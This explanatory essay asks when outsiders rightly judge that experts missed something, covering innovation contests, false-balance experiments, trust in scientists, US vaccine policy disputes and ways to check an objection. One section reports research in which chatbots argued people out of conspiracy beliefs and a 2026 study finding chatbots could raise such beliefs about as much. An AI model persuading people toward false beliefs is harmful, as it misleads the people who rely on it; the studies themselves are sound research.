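A problem may be hard for one field because the method that solves it belongs to another. The aerosol scientists who corrected the five-micron error are one example, and contests make it possible to count other cases. In 2010 Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani published a study of 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on the website InnoCentive. More than 12,000 scientists took part. Anyone could enter, and the companies judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. Entrants were more likely to win the further a problem lay from their own field.

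This doesn't mean that ignorance helps. Most entrants were trained scientists, and an earlier report on the same contests found that most winners had adapted a solution that they or others had already developed. The problems were also unusual, because companies mostly posted ones that their own laboratories had failed to solve, so people from the obvious field had already tried them. Someone from a distant field has a better chance on these leftover problems than on the ones that specialists solve every day.

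Even under these favourable conditions, most entries failed. Entrants solved 49 of the 166 problems, or about 30%, but each problem attracted about ten entries on average, so only about 3% of entries succeeded. The companies had also described exactly what they needed and could test whether a solution worked. People who ask why specialists "don't just" do something have usually had neither advantage.

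Specialists may also discourage newcomers without meaning to. In 2019 Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin published a study of 452 leading life scientists who had died while still active. After a death, publications in the scientist's field by former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive. Publications by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by nearly 9%, and an unusually large share of them became highly cited. Many of these researchers were new to the field and drew on different earlier work.

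Very few of the stars could have blocked rivals directly, for example by controlling grants or editing journals. The researchers think outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer newcomers entered fields where the star's allies held influential positions. The findings suggest that a field can neglect good ideas for years without anyone rejecting them. But citations measure attention rather than truth, and the newcomers were professional scientists, so the study does not show that the old leaders were wrong or that laypeople could have corrected them.

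### Judging an unfamiliar field

An outsider seldom knows in advance whether a field has problems like these. In *Some Heuristics for Evaluating the Soundness of the Academic Mainstream* (2011), a LessWrong member who writes as Vladimir_M proposed two quick tests. The first is whether the field still has interesting problems that capable people can solve. If it does, researchers can make a career from honest work, but if not, they are likely to produce impressive-looking work that leads nowhere instead of admitting it. The second is whether people have an ideological or financial stake in the answers. Vladimir_M considers such stakes the greater danger, because a field without good problems usually overstates small results, whereas a politicised one can lose touch with reality. The table shows where the post places several subjects.

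| | Little ideology or money at stake | Much at stake |
|---|---|---|
| **Solvable problems remain** | History of uncontroversial subjects | Modern political history, research on intelligence |
| **Few solvable problems remain** | Parts of theoretical physics and computer science, nutrition | Macroeconomics |

This is compatible with Yudkowsky's view that easy opportunities nobody has taken are a sign of failure, because the two writers mean different things, and a field could easily have plenty of both. Vladimir_M means problems that specialists can solve and will get credit for solving, which keep a field honest, whereas Yudkowsky means useful things that nobody would be rewarded for doing.

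The placings are one person's opinion, and nobody can test them without an independent way of knowing which fields are sound. The post names historical linguistics as an exception to the first test, since its specialists have no good way of dating the oldest language families and firmly reject the bad methods others offer. The writer could not think of an exception to the second.

The post says that ideology raises a red flag in climate science and that contrarians there deserve a hearing. One reader replied that he had once been sceptical for the same reason and had then used his knowledge of physics to check several of the sceptics' main arguments, including the claims that natural causes explain recent warming and that extra carbon dioxide can no longer trap much heat. He found that the academic researchers were right every time, and that ideology and money had damaged the critics' arguments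 more than the central science. A red flag is therefore a reason to check the critics' claims as carefully as the field's own.

Macroeconomics fails both tests. If that is right, it weakens the case for trusting the Bank of Japan's economists and economists who write blogs equally.

### Where objections usually fail

Yudkowsky would never claim to predict a large company's share price in three months better than the market. Traders quickly find out whether they were right, thousands of them can act without asking permission, and anyone who finds even a 1% systematic error can make a fortune. An amateur investor who says he tripled his money through skill was almost certainly lucky or took risks he didn't notice.

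The same three features count against outsiders elsewhere. Quick feedback shows specialists their mistakes. Under open competition, someone with an idea needs to convince only one of many firms or laboratories, whereas the Bank of Japan's critics had to convince one particular committee. And if an alternative is cheap to test, someone who would profit from it has probably tried it. All three features applied to some degree to the student's idea for Centaur, since a processor firm that ignored an easy way to improve its chips would lose customers to Intel and AMD. They also apply to the idea that supermarkets could sell far more jam by offering fewer kinds.

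In an old joke among economists, one of them refuses to believe in a $20 note on the pavement because somebody would already have picked it up. Five of the 20 young people Yudkowsky asked had in fact found such a note. But he would doubt what he saw if a note seemed to have lain for hours on the floor of New York's Grand Central Station. One of his readers added that whether a note is likely to be real also depends on how common fakes are, and that ideas fail far more often than $20 notes turn out to be fake.

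If an idea is cheap to test, the lack of any published test counts against it only if somebody had a reason to run one. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression, and the usual treatment, sitting in front of a bright lamp, had not helped. He found no study of much stronger lighting, so he spent about $600 and hung 130 LED bulbs in their home. Her symptoms mostly went away that winter and partly returned the next, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. Nobody can patent the idea of using more bulbs, which may be why he found no research on it.

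One person's recovery is weak evidence, because depression often changes by itself. In a small randomised trial published in 2022, Julia Sandkühler and colleagues later compared very bright whole-room lighting with standard lamps in 62 patients. Both groups improved considerably and by about the same amount. So the bulbs seem to be a reasonable alternative to the lamp, but the trial did not show that they are better, or that they work for people the lamp did not help.

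Where competition is open, an outsider who is right may not stay ahead for long. The economists Jahn Hakes and Raymond Sauer examined baseball salaries and found that teams had been paying too little for players who were good at getting on base. By 2004, a year after the best-selling book *Moneyball* described Oakland's methods, this underpayment had disappeared. Rival teams had hired people who thought like Bill James, so by 2005 the scouts already knew what fans were criticizing them for missing.

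## What do these claims do to public debate?

A baseball team that follows a bad critic loses games and soon learns the critic was wrong. Newspaper readers and voters seldom get such clear evidence, so a claim that the experts missed something can influence public debate for years whether or not it is true. Researchers have measured part of this influence, mainly the effect on how divided people think experts are. They know less about why such claims spread. In American vaccine policy, the consequences are still unfolding.

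### A dissenter beside a consensus

Journalists often report a dispute by quoting one person from each side. When nearly all specialists agree, critics call this false balance. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether it misleads people even when they are shown how many experts are on each side.

Koehler's first three experiments recruited about 800 people. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a good, mixed or bad review, and estimated the film's overall score out of 100. Some also read a line from the best review and a line from the worst, and knew that he had picked them for that reason. These people distinguished slightly less well between films that critics agreed were good and films that got a mixed reception. In the first experiment, the average gap between their estimates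 for the two kinds of film was 34.3 points, compared with 35.4 for people who saw no quotations. In the third, where people had to rate each quotation before scoring the film, the gap was 30.5 with quotations and 35.1 without.

Koehler then used real polls of leading economists. Each of 393 Americans read one of four statements and the percentage of economists who agreed with it. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The economists were divided on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, with 38% agreeing and 36% disagreeing. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. The comments made little difference on the divided questions. Where economists largely agreed, the comments made people see less agreement and doubt that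 there was enough to guide policy.

The effect was modest and explained about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement. It was not statistically significant when Koehler asked how many of another 20 economists would agree, so people had probably not forgotten the percentages. The quotations seem to have changed how strong the agreement felt more than people's estimates of how many economists were on each side.

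The comments' effect is surprising because the dissenters barely disagreed. The economist who disagreed about the carbon tax said that neither it nor fuel-economy rules would work, not that the tax would cost more. Another, who disagreed that letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers, called it "probably a good policy".

Imundo and Rapp (2021) found a similar effect for climate change, which people tend to feel more strongly about than taxi fares. In three experiments, contrarian statements lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even alongside a statement of the consensus view. The contrarian statements included claims such as "climate change is not a problem", according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021). It made no difference whether the contrarian had relevant expertise.

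The reduction disappeared when people then read a statement stressing the broad agreement among experts. This seems to conflict with Koehler's result, since his participants also had information about the consensus. But none of his groups read the quotations without the percentages, so the percentages may have prevented a larger effect. A plain sentence about what most experts think may also work better than a table.

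Inviting more experts to a debate may not help. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) showed 887 people mock television debates about a vaccine for an invented disease. They found no evidence that having five supporters against one opponent protected viewers' attitudes better than having three against three. Warning viewers about false balance beforehand reduced the opponent's influence, at least among university students.

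People who think experts are divided may also become less sure of the science. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* reports two experiments, one with 755 people, in which brief misinformation led people to perceive less agreement among climate scientists. The misinformation affected even people who already strongly supported the science. But a laboratory effect from a single message doesn't show how long the change lasts, or how hundreds of conflicting messages over several years affect people.

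To avoid false balance, a journalist has to find out how specialists are divided, which can be difficult. In September 2025 President Trump told pregnant women to avoid paracetamol because of a supposed link with autism. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* (2026), a review article, argues that reports which presented his warning and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid repeated the errors of earlier reporting on vaccines and autism. This is a fair criticism of reports that treated the link as being as likely as not, since a large Swedish study comparing siblings had found none. But some researchers had reported an association and recommended caution, so scientific opinion was less one-sided than it is on vaccines and autism.

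### Why accounts of expert error spread

Several large studies have found that people are more likely to click on or share messages that are negative, false or about political opponents. Claire Robertson and colleagues (2023) analysed experiments in which the website Upworthy had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same story. Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the rate of clicks by about 2.3%. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018) followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter that fact-checkers had judged true or false. People were 70% more likely to share the false ones, which also tended to be more novel. In a 2021 study of 2.7 million posts by American politicians and news organisations, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that each word referring to the other political side raised a post's odds of being shared by 67%.

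Accounts of expert blunders are usually negative and often surprising, and if people associate the experts with a political party, they also attack an opponent. These studies therefore suggest that such accounts should spread well, but none tested this directly. A frightening warning from an expert would also have some of the same advantages.

The evidence on podcasts and newsletters mostly shows how common such accounts are, or that people pay for them. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution searched 36,603 episodes of 79 political podcasts and found false or unsubstantiated claims in about one in twenty, but this doesn't show that the claims won listeners. In 2022 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that five authors who opposed vaccines earned at least $2.5 million a year on the newsletter service Substack. Some people can make a good living from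 attacking expert advice, but the estimate doesn't show whether they earn more than they would by defending it. A fair test would compare writers of similar skill and fame on both sides.

There is even less evidence about political campaigns. The findings of Rathje and colleagues give politicians a reason to attack experts whom voters already see as opponents, but the study measured how often people shared posts, not how they voted. Companies and pressure groups also have a lot to gain from offering journalists a dissenting expert when the evidence clearly goes against them, because a journalist who quotes both sides looks fair.

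### How much people trust scientists

People still tend to trust scientists, despite these prominent attacks. For *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people, mostly in 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was below the midpoint. Scientists were rated higher on competence than on other qualities. 78% of people thought them qualified to do important research, 57% thought most of them honest, and 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. Many people who doubt scientists may therefore accept that scientists know more than they do.

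Americans' trust in scientists has fallen since the start of the pandemic but remains fairly high. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of adults with at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public interest fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in late 2023. It was 76% in October 2024 and much the same a year later. In 2024, majorities in both parties had this confidence, though it was more common among Democrats (88%) than Republicans (66%).

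Trust in an agency can fall much faster. The health research organisation KFF found that 63% of Americans trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines in September 2023, but about half did by early 2026. Democrats accounted for much of the later decline. That decline came after a critic of the CDC's vaccine experts took charge of the department that runs the agency.

These surveys don't show how much of the loss of trust comes from accounts of expert error, because people also lived through the pandemic, official mistakes and growing political hostility during the same years. People can also have high trust in scientists generally without accepting their advice on a particular vaccine or crop. A minority who don't accept it can matter a great deal if the disease is as contagious as measles, or if one of them takes office.

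### American vaccine policy

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a lawyer who had campaigned against vaccines for years, became US health secretary in February 2025. In May, he told Congress that people should not take medical advice from him. That summer, he told Tucker Carlson in an interview that trusting the experts was a feature of religion and totalitarianism, not of science or democracy.

Kennedy is right that an expert's authority doesn't make a claim true. But scientists have to trust one another's work all the time, as Hardwig's 99 physicists did, and few parents can check vaccine trials themselves. A health department also asks the public to trust somebody's judgement when it recommends some vaccines and not others.

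In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the outside experts who advise the CDC on vaccines. Once the CDC adopts the committee's recommendations, they influence what insurers pay for. ACIP also decides which vaccines a federal programme provides free to children.

Kennedy said that conflicts of interest had long plagued the committee, that it approved almost everything put before it, and that only a clean sweep would restore public confidence. His supporters could point out that vaccine experts often have ties to manufacturers, which Goldman would count as relevant evidence. But the ties would also have to be large enough to explain the committee's decisions. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues (2025) reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that the share of members declaring a conflict fell from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.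 Even a competent committee would probably approve most vaccines, because manufacturers usually abandon weak candidates before they reach it.

The new committee included at least one specialist. Its first chair, Martin Kulldorff, had helped develop statistical methods for monitoring vaccine safety and co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration. Critics objected that many other members had little experience with vaccines and that several had already spoken against them.

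In an early decision in September 2025, the new committee recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). Among toddlers, the combined injection causes about one more fever-related seizure per 2,300 to 2,600 children than separate injections do. Earlier experts knew about this risk, and the CDC already preferred separate injections for the first dose, which most children received. The new committee gave the risk more weight than the old one had and removed an option that some families had found convenient.

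In December the committee also stopped recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns, leaving the decision to parents and doctors if the mother had tested negative for the virus. In January 2026, the CDC cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating all children.

Officials argued that the United States recommended more vaccines than comparable countries, such as Denmark, and that a shorter list might win back public trust. This was reasonable to raise, since competent specialists in other countries had reached different conclusions. It was also an appeal to foreign experts. Critics answered that Denmark has a smaller population and universal health care, and tests pregnant women for hepatitis B more reliably. A dose of the vaccine at birth gives some protection to American babies whose mothers' infections go undetected. A policy that works in Denmark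 might therefore do more harm in the United States.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and in March 2026 a federal court blocked both the new appointments and the schedule changes. Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026) explains that the case depended on a law governing how federal agencies make decisions. The court was therefore not deciding which vaccines children need.

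In June a new charter narrowed ACIP's role in recommending vaccines and put more emphasis on other ways of preventing disease. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reports critics' fears about the change. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that decisions on vaccine recommendations had stopped by September, although the FDA had recently approved a new flu vaccine that tested well in older adults.

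Each side blames the other for the standstill. At an appeal hearing on 6 October, the government's lawyer said the committee could not meet because the courts might also block any new members (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The appeal judges also had doubts about the order, and one said he couldn't tell what authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. But there would have been no order if Kennedy had not replaced the committee.

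*ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, November 2026) lists some of the consequences. Its publisher, a medical society, is one of the plaintiffs. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, said that nobody was updating the recommendations for seasonal respiratory vaccines or deciding whether to recommend an extra, early measles dose during the current outbreak. Medical societies have issued their own recommendations but cannot decide what the federal programme covers. The health department is accepting nominations for new ACIP members until 31 December.

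The changes have not yet increased public trust, one of their stated aims. Trust in the CDC's vaccine information fell after Kennedy took office. Their effect on health is harder to measure because vaccination rates were already falling. The share of American children starting school with both measles vaccinations dropped from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25, and nearly all those children were due their vaccinations before Kennedy took office.

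The dispute has also changed what it means to trust the experts. When an agency agrees with most specialists, people can follow the advice of both. American parents now often have to choose between the government's advice and their paediatrician's. Demetre Daskalakis, a former senior CDC official, advises doctors to check the agency's website against other sources.

### When officials overstate agreement

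Officials can also damage public debate by claiming more agreement or certainty than there is. *In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, argues that this happened during the pandemic. They point out that several pre-pandemic plans had found weak evidence for measures such as border closures and had warned about their costs. When governments adopted such measures in 2020, officials, scientists and journalists often treated people who raised those costs as ignorant or immoral.

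In October 2020, Francis Collins, then head of the National Institutes of Health, sent an email about the Great Barrington Declaration. He called its authors "fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal. Collins later said that public health officials had attached infinite value to stopping the disease and none to whether this disrupted people's lives.

Macedo and Lee also point out that Democratic and Republican states in the US had similar death rates before vaccines arrived, although the Democratic ones generally kept schools closed and other restrictions in place for longer. Critics object that the virus struck New York and its neighbours early, before anyone could prepare, which raised the death toll in Democratic states for reasons unrelated to later policy. People also changed their behaviour without orders. The earlier plans mostly concerned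 influenza, and some measures might work better against a different virus.

These are good reasons to doubt that the comparison shows restrictions were useless. They are weaker as a reply to the complaint about public debate, which would stand even if every restriction had saved lives. Critics also say the book exaggerates how far dissenters were silenced, since the people who wrote the declaration met the US health secretary and appeared widely in the media. But dissenters also needed a serious answer from their colleagues, which access to politicians could not replace. Macedo and Lee are not epidemiologists, but the way institutions handle disagreement is close to their own field.

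Peter Sandman, who advised governments, companies and activists on risk communication for about 50 years, has an explanation for such overstatement. On any narrow question, he says, only a handful of people produce and examine the data. Most experts who appear in public are second-hand experts, who know what that handful concluded but have not examined the evidence themselves. This works well when the handful agree and are right, but if they are wrong or divided, the second-hand experts may repeat one group's view as if it were everyone's.

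Sandman thinks dissent tends to disappear from public view once about three-quarters of experts agree, because the rest have trouble getting funding or fear for their careers. Suppose 30 of 40 specialists hold one view and all of them say so publicly, but only 2 of the 10 who disagree do. The public then sees 30 experts against 2, so 75% agreement looks like 94%. A hundred second-hand experts who, like Goldman's disciples, repeat the majority view would make the agreement look even stronger without adding any evidence.

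Sandman says that his evidence is anecdotal, and the three-quarters figure is a guess. He also supports public health and thinks its experts are usually closer to the truth than their critics. A doctor does nothing wrong by reporting a well-founded consensus without having read every trial, but it is harmful to present that report as an independent judgement or to leave out specialists who disagree.

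One experiment suggests that hiding problems reduces public trust. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes different descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust. An official who wants to maximize vaccination this month may therefore be tempted to leave out the drawbacks, even though this would reduce the trust that the authorities will need later.

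Critics of overconfident experts can be overconfident too. Outside the Beltway's *The Experts Were Wrong on COVID* reasonably objects that scientists ridiculed the idea of a lab leak when they could have said an animal origin was their best guess. But it also says that officials "flat out lied" about masks to protect supplies, although the CDC had given similar advice long before the shortage.

### *Don't Look Up*

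Appeals to trust experts can rest on stories as simple as the ones about stupid experts. In the 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy the Earth, and politicians, journalists and a technology billionaire ignore or exploit their warning. Many viewers concluded that people should listen to scientists. In Astral Codex Ten's *Movie Review*, Scott Alexander points out that the film's scientific institutions are mostly wrong or lying. The head of NASA says there is nothing to worry about, and Nobel laureates endorse the billionaire's disastrous plan to mine the comet. One of the two astronomers keeps telling the truth and ends up bagging groceries.

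Alexander thinks the slogan "trust science" covers two opposite stories. In one, a brave individual with the evidence exposes a lie told by respectable institutions. In the other, sensible people follow the institutions while cranks rave against them. People can use whichever story suits the dispute and claim to be trusting science either way. He says the film contradicts itself about whom to believe, and that its only consistent message is that the question is easy. By the end the comet is visible, so viewers can feel cleverer than the crowd without knowing any astronomy.

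Others read the film differently. Prindle Institute (2022) notes that the head of NASA is a political appointee trained as an anaesthetist, which gives viewers a reason to discount her, though that reason doesn't apply to the Nobel laureates. NonZero Newsletter suggests that the film may blame elites at least as much as the people who distrust them. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On "Don't Look Up"* thought it was about a society that cannot stay focused on even a simple problem.

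Alexander may therefore be wrong about what the film means, but his objection to the slogan doesn't depend on his interpretation. "Trust the experts" doesn't help a character who has to choose between the astronomers and the Nobel laureates. It would help more to notice that the laureates work for the man who wants to mine the comet. Real disputes are harder because the danger is seldom visible and both sides often have something to gain.

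## What helps people judge whether the experts missed something?

"Trust the experts" and "do your own research" are too general to help someone with a particular objection. Researchers have tested more specific kinds of help, such as asking people to explain how a policy would work, telling them how many specialists agree, and answering their own reasons for doubt. These experiments mostly measured whether people's views became more moderate or closer to the experts', not whether people got better at telling a sound objection from an unsound one.

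### Explaining how a policy works

People who try to explain how a zip works become less sure that they understand it. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the same happens with politics. In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After they explained step by step how two of the policies worked, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

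Opinions also became slightly more moderate. Among the 87 people who had stated their positions beforehand, the average distance from the middle of the scale fell from 1.41 to 1.28 points, out of a possible 3. In a second experiment with 112 people, opinions became more moderate after people explained how a policy worked, but not after they listed reasons for their position. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that reasons can rest on values or hearsay, whereas an explanation exposes the missing steps. In a third experiment, people with strong views were less likely to donate a 20-cent bonus to an advocacy group if they had first explained the policy.

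These samples were small, and the effect on opinions has not held up well. Other researchers repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. Participants again felt that they understood less after explaining, but their positions did not become significantly more moderate. FORRT, which keeps a public record of replications, lists a 2023 study by Walker and colleagues in which people's positions were more extreme after they explained the policy. However, *Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times* found that the more people's sense of understanding fell, the more they moderated their views on restrictions, though this correlation is weaker evidence than the replications.

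Trying to explain a proposal is an easy way to find out that you don't understand it, but it may not change your opinion. A moderate opinion is also not always more accurate. An outsider who was strongly and correctly convinced that the virus spread through the air would have become less accurate by adopting a more moderate view.

### Telling people how many experts agree

In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Before reading this, people underestimated the figure by about 12 percentage points on average. The table shows the differences between people who read the message and a control group, in standard deviations.

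| Outcome | Effect of the message |
|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

People's own belief that humans cause climate change shifted about a fifth as much as their estimate of what scientists think, and their support for action hardly changed. A pooled analysis of 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination found a similar gap, with an effect of 0.55 on perceived consensus and 0.12 on belief. The samples from the 27 countries were not representative, since 68% of participants had a university degree, but the effects on belief and support varied little between countries.

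*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants and did find an increase in support for public action. The effect it estimated was indirect, through people's beliefs and worry. A small indirect effect can exist even if a single study finds no direct one, so the two results are compatible. Neither result suggests that one sentence about consensus will change many people's politics.

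The message corrected misperceptions more among people who distrusted climate scientists, mainly because they had started with lower estimates of scientific agreement. Someone can learn that scientists agree and still think they are wrong, so this result need not conflict with Merkley's finding that distrustful people became more opposed to the experts after hearing about a consensus.

The effect can last when people have a decision to make. *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) found that 90% of Czech doctors trusted the vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50%. Telling people the true figure increased vaccination, and the difference persisted over nine months. However, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, which reports studies run in December 2021, found that people who perceived more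 expert agreement supported vaccination more, but found no evidence that changing this perception changed their support. By then vaccines had been available for about a year, so many people may already have made up their minds.

A consensus figure is useful to someone who wrongly thinks specialists are divided, but it doesn't show whether they ever considered a particular option. For example, the student at Centaur would have learned nothing about a second core from hearing that 97% of engineers agreed on how caches work.

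### Answering the person's own reasons

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI chatbot then argued against that evidence over several rounds. The researchers reported that belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later.

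*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the public dataset had problems and that the researchers found they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently. Costello and colleagues have since deposited a correction archive. The exact figures from 2024 deserve some caution, but members of the same group have found the effect again in newer experiments.

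*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether the chatbot's facts or its patient manner lowered people's belief. The study changed one feature of the conversation at a time for 1,290 Americans. The table shows how far belief fell, on a scale from 0 to 100, in six of the eight versions.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Chatbot instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
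| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. In that version the chatbot used more stories and appeals to empathy, and being kind while giving few facts had little effect. The other versions may differ by smaller amounts, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points.

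In a second experiment, belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about it and by 1.4 points after one about an unrelated topic. A single written message that addressed the person's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points and had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect. Most people still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Of those who began above the middle of the scale, 23% ended below it after a full conversation.

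Facts seem to work better when they address a person's own reasons for a belief. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days of each event, conversations with a chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation. Compared with a list of the known facts, they lowered it by 5.6 points in the Trump case and 6.5 in the Kirk case. Little was known about Trump's attacker, so the chatbot relied more on pointing out how much was still uncertain.

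The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the first experiment, people who had discussed the theory were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on Trump's life. About a month after the second experiment, those who had discussed the theory were no less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about a later mass shooting, though they scored 3.3 points lower on belief in conspiracies in general.

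These people often revised their opinions when given relevant information, as did those who read the missing arguments about the fictional school. But the experimenters had decided in advance which way belief should move. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as they could lower it. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate information cut the rise by about two-thirds but left the fall about the same. Someone who finds a chatbot's answer convincing still needs to check its facts, for the same reason that Alexander stopped trusting his own reaction to books about ancient history.

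### Checking an objection

An outsider who wants to know whether specialists missed something needs a method that could give either answer. The cases of successful and failed objections suggest six steps:

1. State the option precisely enough that someone could tell whether it had been tried.
2. Find the field's own name for it and search under that name.
3. Find the specialists' stated reason for not using it.
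4. Decide whether they overlooked it, rejected it, or favour it but can't act on it.
5. Ask what the critic would lose by being wrong.
6. Find the cheapest test that could show that the option doesn't work.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a mistake people have made. The idea behind the student's question about Centaur looked much less like an easy win once someone explained that the two cores had to agree about the contents of memory. Anyone puzzled by sand on a building site will find engineers' explanations much faster by searching for "preload" than "pile of sand".

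A search can end too early if it finds only the original reason for a practice, because the reason that matters is the one that applies today. Simple Thread notes that people often find new uses for old software features, so a feature can still matter after its first purpose has gone. Its example is a fence built to protect sheep from wolves. The sheep and wolves are gone, but the fence now keeps a neighbour's dog out of the flower beds.

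If you can't find a stated reason, asking a specialist is often the quickest way to learn whether anyone considered the option. A question like "What goes wrong if you do it this way?" is more useful than "Why don't you just do it?" because it prompts the specialist to explain the constraint rather than defend the current approach.

What a critic stands to lose is weaker evidence than the specialists' reason. Someone who risks money or a reputation has some motive to check a claim, while a newsletter writer may gain readers whether or not it is true. But a critic who is serious enough to take that risk can still be wrong. Saar Wilf bet heavily on a laboratory origin for COVID-19 and lost.

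A critic's behaviour can help people decide which objections to check first. *The Outside View* (2022), a post in Hillel Wayne's newsletter Computer Things, lists nine warning signs in people who promote new ideas in software. They include dismissing other methods without trying to understand them and refusing to admit any drawbacks. Wayne says none of the signs is decisive, and he thinks one well-known programmer is wrong about many things despite showing almost none of them. Checking for the signs saves time, but examining the proposal itself is better when there is time to do so.

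Luu's advice in *Cocktail party ideas* applies at every step. He tries to notice the feeling of glossing over something he doesn't really understand, and when he finds he missed the feeling, he goes back to work out why. He admits this is unreliable, partly because the part of the mind that produces the feeling may not detect that anything is missing. He also thinks a checklist for examining one's own reasoning would depend on the same feeling.

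That is a good objection to any procedure people can carry out entirely in their heads. It applies less to searching for a specialist's reason or running a test, which can turn up a problem the outsider never felt. This kind of feedback is slow, as Luu says, so it makes sense to save it for ideas that matter. He also distinguishes problems that reading can solve from those that take practical experience. He guesses that a fast reader could read the texts for most technical degrees in 40 to 100 hours, but some parts of a problem take thousands of hours of applied work to understand.

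An objection that passes all six steps may still be wrong. As the base-rate calculation showed, if sound objections are rare, most objections with even a good sign in their favor are unsound. The last step, testing the objection, therefore matters most, and if no test is practical, the outsider should be less confident.

### Why American subways cost so much

Luu heard people at parties discuss the high cost of building public transport in the United States. The first part of New York's Second Avenue Subway, which opened in 2017, cost about $4.5 billion for less than three kilometres of new line and three new stations. In 2011, the blogger Alon Levy, who trained as a mathematician, not an engineer, began comparing such costs with those of foreign projects. Levy later helped lead the Transit Costs Project at New York University, whose main report, published in 2023, found that New York's projects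 cost about 20 times as much per kilometre as Seoul's.

"American subways cost too much" is too vague to check. A precise version is that New York could build the same length of line, with stations for the same number of passengers, for much less money, after adjusting for price differences between countries. This version also doesn't depend on any theory of why costs are high.

The search term matters here too, because much of the research on expensive infrastructure is about cost overruns, the difference between the forecast and the final bill. A subway can come in on budget and still cost ten times as much as one abroad. Specialists had thought of comparing costs between countries before Alon Levy did. In 2008 Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues published a study of urban rail costs per kilometre in several countries. But American agencies had not made such comparisons a normal part of planning.

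Differences between projects can't explain a gap as large as the one between New York and Seoul. Defenders of the agencies can reasonably say that no two projects are alike, and that one figure may include trains or design work that another leaves out. These differences matter when one city's costs are 30% higher than another's. But even if New York's figure covered 50% more than Seoul's, the ratio would still be about 13 to 1.

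#### Popular explanations

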